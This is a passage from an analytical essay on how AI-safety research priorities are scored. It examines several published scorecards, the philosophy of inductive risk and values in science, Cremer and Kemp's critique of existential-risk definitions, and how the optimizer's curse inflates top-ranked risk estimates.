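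A funder with different values could give importance more weight than tractability, since the full results include both. But it would have to ask the experts again if it wanted to replace the threshold with extinction or with harms to privacy.

### Who rated what

About half of the respondents who described themselves worked in academia, only one worked mainly for a government, and 84% of them gave machine learning or computer science as their main field. Most areas had few raters, and different people rated different areas, so the ranking compares the opinions of separate small groups. If the three people who rated the importance of capability forecasting were more generous than the sixteen who rated hidden capabilities, that may explain the order of the two areas.

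People may also favour the kind of work they do. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. They report that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, and call this a strong signal for funders. It seems to me weak evidence about the field, because respondents rated areas they had chosen to specialise in.

The survey left 29 areas unranked because fewer than three people rated their importance or their tractability. These include every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. A funder therefore cannot infer anything about an area's merit from a missing rank. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many machine-learning academics in the sample may have skewed the responses towards topics popular in their own field.

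The survey presents its results as "directional" and as one piece of evidence among many. It acknowledges that its two-year, $10 million test puts slower or more expensive research at a disadvantage. Respondents proposed 16 research directions that its list had missed. The ratings are also nearly two years old, and when the survey was published in May 2025, it noted that new reasoning models had already raised problems it did not cover.

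### Scorecards from 2020 to 2022

Some earlier scorecards came from one or two researchers. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas out of ten for their helpfulness to "existential safety", their educational value, and their neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". These are his scores for five of the areas:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
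|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-making agents) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The table has no column for probability or tractability. It accounts for stakes through the definition of existential safety, which covers risks at least comparable to human extinction "in terms of their moral significance", so which outcomes qualify depends on the reader's ethics. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction would include it, and might then rate accountability research even higher.

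Critch explains much of his reasoning in words, which helps a reader more than the scores do. He values fairness research partly because it shows that companies can meet a public demand on AI, which makes later demands harder to dismiss as impossible. A reader could reject that political forecast and lower the score without changing any moral view. For agent foundations, he calculates that if AI systems perform some operation a million times, being 55% sure that no repetition causes a disaster requires being about 99.99994% sure of each one. The calculation is useful, but the area's helpfulness score of 3 out of 10 doesn't show how he used it.

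Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out research problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) rated twelve problems under these headings in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, scoring each from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They defined importance as "the amount of risk reduced, assuming substantial progress", and counted a problem as more important if it bears on many ways an existential catastrophe could happen. They called the ratings rough estimates.

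Nine of the twelve problems received three dots for importance and the other three received two, so importance hardly affects the order. When the dots are multiplied, four problems tie for first place with 18: honest AI, AI that avoids seeking power, moral decision-making, and machine learning for cyberdefence. Cyberdefence scores 18 with only two dots for importance. Transparency (understanding a model's inner workings) has three dots for importance but comes last with a score of 3, because it has only one dot each for neglectedness and tractability.

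A companion post by Hendrycks and a co-author gives a short reason for each rating. Honest AI gets three dots for importance because it would greatly reduce the probability of "a whole class of failure modes". The post does not quantify that probability or the reduction. It also lists objections, some of which concern values. For example, building AI that can do original moral philosophy, one of the twelve problems, also gets three dots for importance, and the post mentions the objection that moral philosophy makes no progress. A reader who accepts that objection should lower the rating, however likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

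### Two ways to misuse the framework

Hendrycks and Mazeika also warned of two common mistakes in using the three factors. One is to forget that the factors measure the value of a little more work on a problem. That measure suits an individual researcher, but they consider it unsuitable for whole research communities, influential thinkers or grantmakers. If everyone left the crowded problems, they would soon be neglected.

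The earlier example, in which a healthy year of life cost $400 while the world spent $20 million a year on a problem, shows how large this error can be. If nine funders each read that figure and added $20 million, they would raise the cost of a healthy year to about $4,000. Each funder would have used the formula correctly, but only for one more dollar. Large funders can still use the framework, but they need to estimate the effect of the whole grant and find out what other funders plan to do.

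The other mistake is to give neglectedness too much weight because it is often the easiest factor to estimate. Researchers sometimes dismiss a problem just because other people are already interested in it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the choice should depend on the product of all three factors, not on whether neglectedness passes a threshold. The same argument applies to the 2025 survey's tractability cut-off, which kept access control off the shortlist despite its importance rating of 4.75.

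### Scorecards from 2026

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked ways to protect AI systems from theft and attack and to limit the attacks that AI makes possible. They drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. One list gives the ten most important areas and another the ten most cost-effective. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranks first for importance, while a shared hub of security tools and guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness. With separate lists, readers can see that the most important area need not be the best use of the next dollar. Neither list gives the probability or size of the harm alongside its ranks.

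Gekker and colleagues are unusually open about who might gain from their scorecard. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Standards for security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that such standards could expand Irregular's market, and they asked independent reviewers to check whether the scoring favoured the company. A commercial interest could bias a ranking even if everyone involved kept credence and stakes separate.

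Other priority-setting documents from 2026 have different purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* arranges research by policy area. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, rates risks but does not assess how tractable it is to reduce them.

### Blending and feedback in the scorecards

The four scorecards that rate or rank research compare as follows:

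| Scorecard | Probability of harm | Stakes | Who scored | What a reader can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | None in the table | Comparable to extinction or worse | One researcher | The weight of helpfulness, education and neglect |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | None for each problem | Mainly existential risk | Two researchers | The weight of each factor |
| O'Brien and colleagues | None | More than 100 deaths or $10 billion | 53 experts, in fields they chose | The weight of importance and tractability |
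| Gekker and colleagues | None beside the ranks | None beside the ranks | More than 20 leaders and experts | Which of two lists to use |

These scorecards are good evidence that the rankings mix values with beliefs about risk, though the mixing is milder than in comparisons of whole causes. Most of the scorecards describe the harm their scorers had in mind, and several show importance separately from other factors. But readers can't work out from any of the importance scores how likely the scorer thought the harm was.

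The scorecards disagree about interpretability. Critch gave it the joint highest score for helpfulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave transparency full marks for importance but low marks for everything else. In the 2025 survey, work on checking and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th out of 76, and the analysis of features and circuits inside models ranked 60th. These scorers may have disagreed about how likely AI systems are to deceive people, how much interpretability would help, or which harms count. The field also changed between 2020 and 2025. Unless scorers state their credences separately, nobody can tell how much better evidence about AI would reduce their disagreement.

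Scorecards provide much less evidence about feedback, since each records opinions from only one period. O'Brien and colleagues hope to run a continuously updated version of their survey. Unless they also ask respondents for the probability of severe harm, the results could show an area rising in importance without showing whether anyone had become more worried.

Funding makes the ratings even harder to interpret. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had granted $25 million for tests of how well AI agents perform realistic tasks, and nine of the survey's 15 shortlisted areas emphasise evaluation, detection or monitoring. The money may have drawn researchers into the field, where they then rated their own work highly, or the funder and the researchers may have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. Either explanation would fit the survey's results.

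## When values may shape beliefs about risk

The published scorecards mix values with beliefs about risk, and critics usually treat that as a fault. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether mixing them is wrong. Much of the argument concerns the value-free ideal, the principle that scientists should keep moral and political values out of their judgements about what is true.

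Even people who defend value-free science let values guide which questions scientists study. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (Heather Douglas, 2007) lists other widely accepted roles for values, such as limiting experiments with human subjects and deciding how to use a technology. By this standard an importance score is acceptable in itself, because a funder choosing what to work on has to decide how much extinction matters compared with malaria. But the score also contains a credence about the risk, and philosophers disagree about whether the stakes may affect that credence.

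### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The best-known argument that they may is in Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner thought it was no use pointing out that scientists choose their problems by their values, because an opponent could reply that the choice comes before the science begins. He argued instead from what scientists do once they have a problem:

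1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

A scientist should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis when one error would be worse than the other. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves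 that way.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single decision would suit both. Applying the doctor's stricter standard would deprive the vet of a usable vaccine. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give both of them the probability and let them decide for themselves. On this view, an organisation that studies AI risk should publish its credences about that risk.

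Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view, and admitted that his account did not look much like science as it is actually practiced. For example, physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probabilities.

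Douglas sides with Rudner. In her view, reporting uncertainty only moves the value judgement back a level, where it is harder to see. For example, epidemiologists often rely on death certificates for causes of death. These are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well, so someone has to decide whether a rough estimate of the error is good enough. Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid such judgements in practice, partly because of how they must communicate their results. An adviser with a vague belief might have to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on an official scale, and could reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm.

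Values could affect estimates of AI risk in the same way. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of catastrophe is between 2% and 10%, and a form asks for one number. If she thinks complacency is worse than alarm, she might write 10%, and readers couldn't tell that her values had affected the figure. Reporting the whole range would avoid most of the problem, though she would still have to judge where the range should end.

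Rudner's rejoinder shows that stating a probability takes judgement. It does not show that the judgement has to weigh harms. Forecasting competitions often penalise people by the square of their error. If a forecaster's real credence is q and she reports r, her expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

The slope of this expression is 2(r − q), so the penalty is smallest when r equals q. The expression doesn't include how bad the catastrophe would be, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report what she believes, however terrible the event. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction after it happened, but an analyst can still hold herself to the same standard.

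### When a small probability is enough

Rudner's disagreement with Jeffrey matters less for someone who only has to decide what to do. Let p be her credence that a danger is real. Suppose that acting against a danger that is not real, a false alarm, costs 1, and that failing to act against a real one, a missed danger, costs 99. The other two outcomes cost nothing. Then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × 1

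expected cost of not acting = p × 99

She should act when 99p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1%. If a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs M, the general rule is to act when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger | Act when credence exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 33 | 99 | 25% |

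Values determine the two costs and therefore the threshold, but they don't affect p. If the threshold is 1%, someone who gives the danger a 2% probability should act even though she believes it is probably not real. If she acted on fifty separate dangers like this one, she should expect 49 false alarms, at a total cost of 49, whereas ignoring all fifty would have an expected cost of 99. Her decision to act would therefore not show that she thought any of the dangers likely, and it could be right even if nearly all of them turned out to be false alarms.

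Jeffrey made a similar point about Socrates, who urged people to seek knowledge even though he was not sure they could find it. If knowledge is valuable enough relative to the effort, seeking it is rational even when the chance of success is one in a thousand. Jeffrey compared this with Pascal's argument for faith in God. In such cases, he wrote, "faith" means committing oneself to a course of action rather than accepting that a claim is true.

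Values and beliefs about risk are easy to confuse in ordinary language. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes four meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's consequences. A funder who calls AI the greatest risk facing humanity may mean only that this product is largest for AI, but a reader could easily think the funder means that catastrophe is likely.

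Some arguments for working on AI safety combine factual claims with a rule for action. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2021 essay by Alex Flint in four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past, uncoordinated development driven by profit adds to the danger, and prudence calls for precaution. The first three are claims about the world, and the fourth is a rule for action. Someone who accepts all four has a reason to act, but the essay's conclusion doesn't commit her to any particular probability of catastrophe.

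The threshold also depends on the action. At a credence of 5%, it could be right to fund research, where a false alarm wastes some money. It could still be wrong to introduce worldwide surveillance, because the harm from a false alarm might be 33 on the same scale, which would put the threshold at 25%. The calculation also assumes that acting removes the danger. If research costs 1 whether or not the danger is real, and has a one in ten chance of preventing a loss of 99, it is worth funding only if p × 0.1 × 99 is greater than 1, which requires a credence just above 10%.

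### Values as a standard of evidence and values as evidence

If values may affect what scientists accept, their influence needs some limit, or people could believe whatever suited them. In *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000), Douglas revived Rudner's argument, holding that scientists must consider moral values wherever an error would have consequences outside science. She later limited values to an indirect role when scientists are deciding what is true. Scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as reasons to believe the claim itself, which she calls the direct role.

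Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. The researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling too many doubtful slides cancerous would lead to needless regulation, while calling too few would leave people exposed. She thinks a pathologist may take these consequences into account when a slide is hard to read. But a pathologist who called a slide healthy because they wanted dioxin to be safe would be using their values as evidence.

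One industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides helped to weaken water standards in Maine. A low tumour count might reflect a strict definition of a tumour, wishful thinking, or an accurate reading of the slides. A critic could not tell which from the count alone, and would need to see the pathologists' criteria and apply them to the slides again.

*The scope of inductive risk* (P. D. Magnus, 2021) makes the distinction more exact. The values that may affect a belief are the benefits and harms of believing or not believing something, given that it is true or that it is false. How good or bad it would be for the thing to be true is irrelevant. For example, having cancer is bad, but if one has it, believing so is good because one can then seek treatment. If one holds a winning lottery ticket, both holding it and believing that one holds it would be good.

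With AI, the permitted and forbidden considerations are unusually easy to mix up because both start from how bad human extinction would be. That is a reason to act on weaker evidence, since it would be terrible to dismiss the danger if it were real, but it is no reason to think that the danger is real. An analyst who raises her estimate of the probability because extinction would be so bad may well believe that she is only being careful.

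Kevin Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, objects that Douglas's distinction can be interpreted in two ways, both with weaknesses. Markus Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, raises another difficulty. When one error is vastly worse than the other, values can decide the matter alone, even if they officially only set the standard of evidence. If missing a danger is a billion times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of about one in a billion. Nearly any credence would pass, so further evidence would hardly ever change the decision. This is a serious problem for existential risk, where some people consider the stakes far higher than that.

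### An ideal reasoner

Dressel's main question is whether a perfect scientist would need moral values at all. He imagines an agent who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and cares more about advancing science than about anything else. She has to make a methodological choice, such as whether to use a certain climate model, without being sure that it will lead to true results. Dressel's threshold for using the model is

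t = (averted error − error) ÷ (averted error − error + truth − missed truth)

Each term is the expected value of an outcome. "Error" is using a model that gives false results, and "missed truth" is rejecting one that would have given true results. If we count a false alarm as an error worth −1 and a missed danger as a missed truth worth −99, and set the other outcomes to zero, the formula gives 1 ÷ 100, the same 1% as before.

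Dressel then divides each value into a scientific part, weighted T, and a part for effects outside science, weighted 1 − T. An agent who sets T to 1 considers only the choice's effects on science. She still has a threshold, because errors also set back research, but she doesn't need ethics to find it. Dressel concludes that Rudner was wrong to think that even a perfect scientist must make moral judgements. One could object that ignoring the wider effects is itself a moral choice. Dressel replies that this choice amounts to saying that value-free science is permissible, which only restates the value-free ideal.

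If two options would be equally good for science, Dressel thinks the agent should choose the one that does more good elsewhere, because choosing at random could lose that benefit without helping science. If one option is clearly better for science, the agent should choose that one. Ties are common when there is little evidence. Dressel cites the philosopher Wendy Parker, who notes that you need to know a great deal to justify a probability of 0.38 over 0.37 or 0.39.

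If an analyst making an AI forecast cannot choose between 3% and 4%, this reasoning might justify reporting 4% out of caution, but it would not justify reporting 30%. Even the small adjustment is unwise if someone will multiply the figure by the stakes, because the badness of the outcome would then count twice. Suppose her credence is 1% and the stakes are 99, so the expected loss is 0.99. If she reports 5% to be on the safe side, the expected loss becomes 4.95, and the danger seems five times as important even though it hasn't changed.

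Dressel recommends that scientists who override a scientific preference for moral reasons say that they chose on ethical grounds. He also takes seriously the worry that value-laden science imposes scientists' values on everyone else. Scientists can publish their value judgements so that others may reject them, but readers can rarely work out what a study would have found with a different model. If an importance score is published with its inputs, readers can work out how different inputs would change it.

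### Where the two sides agree

De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2016), in *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal*, doubt that Rudner's argument threatens the value-free ideal. Like defenders of the ideal, people who use the argument assume that moral and political values have no proper role in determining what the evidence is. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think a real challenge would have to reject this assumption.

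Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas disagree about who should set the standard of evidence, but none of them thinks that a catastrophe becomes more probable because it would be worse. High stakes therefore don't justify a funder in raising its credence in an AI catastrophe, even if it accepts Rudner's whole argument.

Values can affect a probability less obviously, by determining what it refers to. In an example that Dressel discusses, de Melo-Martín and Intemann point out that the probability that a climate model correctly estimates "impacts" depends on what counts as an impact, and so on which goods people think worth protecting. Dressel replies that once people have settled what counts, estimating the probability takes no further value judgement. That seems right, provided that they state their definition, because a 7% chance of "catastrophe" is not a usable credence if the analyst has not defined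 the term.

In *Inductive risk, science, and values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2020) reply to the risk researcher Brian MacGillivray, who defends value-neutral risk assessment. They concede that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument from inductive risk. But they argue that research always involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and that researchers should acknowledge the values involved.

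Those values need not belong to the person doing the work. Magnus describes a student who treats results as significant when the p-value is below 0.05 because a teacher said so. The student may not know that a stricter cut-off would produce fewer false positives and more false negatives. A laboratory technician who follows standard procedures is in a similar position. Magnus uses Per Wikman-Svahn's term "value inertia" for the way old choices persist in conventions and instruments. Sometimes the trade-off reflects nobody's values, as when an engineer on a deadline ships whatever works.

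Scoring systems can have the same inertia. A new employee who scores problems with the 80,000 Hours table adopts its exchange rate whether or not she agrees with it. The experts in the 2025 survey had to use its definition of severe harm. Asking these people about their own values would not reveal where the values in their scores came from. Magnus thinks an institution would be dysfunctional if it constantly re-examined every convention, but that it should be able to re-examine them when its values or circumstances change.

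### Applying the tests to importance scores

An importance score can pass both Douglas's test and the test that allows values to guide the choice of problems. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger from AI is real, but supports safety research because missing a real danger would be so harmful. Its values have affected only how much evidence it requires.

A score that combines the probability of a risk with its stakes is unreliable if the stakes have led someone to raise the probability, and readers can't tell from the combined score whether this has happened. Publishing the probability separately would not prove that it was free of wishful or fearful thinking, but forecasters could at least compare it with the evidence and with their own estimates.

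Jeffrey's stricter test requires a credence that people with different stakes can use, and none of the four research scorecards includes one. The scorers could reply that they were advising readers who shared their concerns. That defence is more convincing for Critch's personal scores than for a survey addressed to funders in general.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a later version of a paper they posted in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the most sweeping charge of mixing values with beliefs about risk. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three moral commitments. Transhumanism holds that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology is valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise total well-being, including by creating more happy lives. Strong longtermism holds that,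 in at least some situations, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future. Cremer and Kemp think that few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

Cremer and Kemp find these commitments in the definition of existential risk. Nick Bostrom's typology includes the failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. They observe that, by this definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would see the two as morally equivalent.

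This part of the critique is persuasive, and it directly concerns beliefs about risk. Suppose three analysts agree that there is a 3% chance of human extinction this century, a 4% chance of a permanent dictatorship without extinction, and a 10% chance that technology permanently stops advancing while people live on comfortably. One counts only extinction as an existential catastrophe and reports 3%. Another adds dictatorship and reports 7%. The third adds stagnation and reports 17%. They have identical beliefs about the future, but a reader would think the third was nearly six times as worried as the first. Cremer and Kemp mention that journalists have repeatedly misreported the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, as the chance of extinction.

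One reply to the charge is that Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, but leaves open what that potential is. He thinks humanity should first make itself safe and then decide, in a "Long Reflection", what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. They also think a definition that leaves its values unstated is harder to challenge than Bostrom's, which makes them explicit.

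Researchers in the field have recognised some of the difficulty. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to. She surveys possible definitions and considers whether to use lost potential or lost expected value, and what kind of probabilities to use. If an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys a large share of the future's expected value, then the definition depends on both forecasts and values. An analyst would need a view about how well the future would otherwise have gone before she could say whether a catastrophe had occurred.

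Another reply is that people with very different values agree that extinction would be bad. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, rather than because it would prevent future lives. Cremer and Kemp think the serious disagreements begin when people compare futures in which humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument likewise supports preventing catastrophes without relying on longtermism. So the charge is weak against a ranking based on the probability of extinction, but much stronger against one that also counts permanent dictatorship or stagnation.

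Cremer and Kemp also object to how the field uses expected value. Bostrom has argued from a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future, which gives an expected 10⁵² lives. With stakes that large, the action threshold would justify a response that was certain to work but would kill a billion people if the alarm was false, at any credence above about one in 10⁴³. No real evidence could reliably push an honest credence below that. This is an extreme case of Dressel's problem of uneven costs, and it supports Cremer and Kemp's concern about dangerous responses to existential risk. They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 11 attacks, as an example of using a threat to justify sweeping powers.

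People in the field often reply that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny, so the case for acting does not depend on astronomical numbers. Cremer and Kemp say this sidesteps the general problem, and they doubt the estimates behind it. For AI, the reply still seems a good one. If someone believes the probability is 5%, ordinary concern for people now alive would justify a great deal of research. But this argument depends almost entirely on the 5%, so those who make it have a special duty to publish the figure and their reasons for it.

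Cremer and Kemp come closest to accusing researchers of letting their values shape their beliefs about AI risk. They argue that researchers prioritise AI over better-understood dangers such as climate change because they can tell a more complete story about how AI might kill everyone. They write that judgements so dependent on speculation will inevitably express researchers' preferences, biases and imagination. AI has become far more capable since they first made this argument, so the existence of powerful systems is less speculative, but the ways such systems might cause extinction are not. Their argument shows that researchers' values could easily influence their probability estimates, but not that those values have raised them. The estimates of people who would prefer AI to be safe are just as open to influence.

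As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose studying how likely catastrophes and extinction are separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They accept that risk analysis will always depend partly on values, and want a wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking. Their proposal resembles Jeffrey's division of labour, in which the scientist states a probability and others decide what to do about it. Separating the two kinds of study would work best for extinction, because researchers can define it without first agreeing on what makes a future good.

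## Ways a ranking could change the probabilities behind it

A risk's high ranking could affect how likely people think it is in several ways. Most directly, people may judge an event more likely because it would be so bad, a possibility psychologists have tested in the laboratory. But even among people who judge each risk quite fairly, a high ranking could go with inflated probabilities because of how they select estimates, spend research money and choose colleagues. Each of these routes would leave different evidence, so we can predict what the record should show if it operates.

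### Why the top estimate is usually too high

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. Every estimate contains some error, and overestimated options tend to rank highest.

Suppose a funder estimates ten risks, each with a true probability of 1%. Her errors have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, so about two-thirds of her estimates fall between 0.32% and 3.2%, and she is as likely to guess low as high. With ten equal options, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). Here that is 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 powers of ten, or a factor of about 5.9. Her top risk will typically appear to have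 a probability of nearly 6%, though it is no more likely than the other nine.

The overestimate grows with the number of risks and with the size of the errors:

| Risks compared, all truly 1% | Top estimate if the typical error is half a power of ten | Top estimate if it is a whole power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 14% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 35% |

In a three-factor ranking, a problem may also come first because its stakes or tractability were overestimated. If the parts of each score other than the credence, taken together, have a separate error of about a factor of three, the top score will typically be about 12 times too high and the credence used to calculate it about 3.5 times too high.

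This is not strictly feedback, because nobody's credence has changed. The 6% estimate was too high before the funder ranked anything, and the ranking only made it the one everyone heard about. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician who studied a related bias in 2007, stresses that the decision may be sound even though the estimate of its value is too optimistic. The funder loses nothing by working on one of ten equal risks, but she will mislead people if she tells them that its probability is 6%.

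Ten equal risks are also the worst case. When the true values differ widely, the risk with the highest estimate is usually the largest one. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gap was two standard deviations, the top estimate was only 0.21 standard deviations too high on average. (The original paper gave 0.05, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007, citing an error in the simulation.) For risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, estimated with the funder's usual error, the top estimate would be about 1.3 times the true value. The curse therefore hardly matters if an AI catastrophe really is ten times as likely as anything else on the list.

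Shared errors also weaken this bias. Suppose two options are equally good, and each is as likely to be overrated as underrated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the decision-maker has a 75% chance of picking an overrated option, because that happens whenever at least one is overrated. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the average bias disappears. An analyst who thinks civilisation is more fragile than it is will overestimate the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI together, but may still rank them correctly.

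The optimizer's curse does more damage when some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 15 well-evidenced projects and 15 speculative ones. Both groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative projects were four times as large. The project with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that the same problem affects AI safety research, because its value is far more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash.

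### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the analyst would have believed before making the estimate:

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

As errors grow relative to the real differences between options, α approaches zero and the estimate counts for less. In titotal's simulation, α was 0.8 for the well-evidenced projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative project needed an estimate four times as high to compete. With this correction, the procedure picked a well-evidenced project 90% of the time and was right in about three-quarters of cases.

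The funder with ten risks can make the same correction in powers of ten. Suppose her prior is centred on 1% and she expects the true risks to vary by half a power of ten, as much as her errors do. Then α is 0.5, and her top estimate of 5.9% shrinks to 2.4%. If she expects the true risks to vary by a whole power of ten, α is 0.8 and the estimate shrinks to 4.1%.

The difficulty with these two answers is that the funder never sees the true risks, so she has to guess how much they vary. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. Readers raised the same problem when Luke Muehlhauser used the curse in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* to justify scepticism about astronomical estimates of the value of work on AI risk. A prior that is too sceptical also shrinks estimates of real outliers too much. If one risk really is 30% and the funder estimates it correctly, an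 α of 0.5 reduces her figure to 5.5%.

Some evaluators make rough corrections anyway. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, multiplies the measured benefit of one deworming treatment by 0.13 because the estimate rests largely on a single experiment. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the curse and relies on close scrutiny of its top charities to reduce it.

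If the curse matters for AI risk, people who estimate the risk independently and from scratch should on average arrive at lower figures than those that first put AI at the top. The original estimates would have been too high from the start and would fall under scrutiny, whereas feedback would make estimates rise after the ranking.

### When a better estimate seems pointless

A high ranking could also keep a credence from being corrected. By the threshold rule, if missing a danger is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is right at any credence above 0.01%. Suppose a funder thinks a careful study is equally likely to leave her with a credence of 5% or 0.5%. She would act in both cases, so the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding after the study minus the expected result of deciding now, is zero for this yes-or-no choice. She therefore shouldn't pay for the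 study, and her credence will stay at 2.75%.

But funders also have to decide how much to spend. Suppose returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours assumes, so that when r dollars already go to the problem the next dollar does p × $400 billion ÷ r of good. She should keep spending until the next dollar does only a dollar's worth of good, which happens when

r = p × $400 billion

The right budget is $20 billion at a credence of 5% and $2 billion at 0.5%. Without the study she would spend $11 billion, which is wrong in either case. The study is worth about $4.3 billion to her, based on a comparison of net benefits, although it could never change her decision about whether to act.

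Published estimates of how much to spend depend on the credence in the same way. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, roughly as US policymakers do. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which could justify spending 5% of GDP a year for two decades if the spending worked well enough. By the same calculation, avoiding a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000 per person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even at a 1% risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, though it assumes that doing so removes the risk completely.

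The credence matters even more for deciding whether to build the technology, a choice people can't make if they can't say whether the risk is 1% or 20%. In a separate set of slides, Jones (2025) weighs faster growth against a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. With logarithmic utility, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If they are somewhat more averse to risk, the limit drops to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates.

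### Nanda's 1% argument

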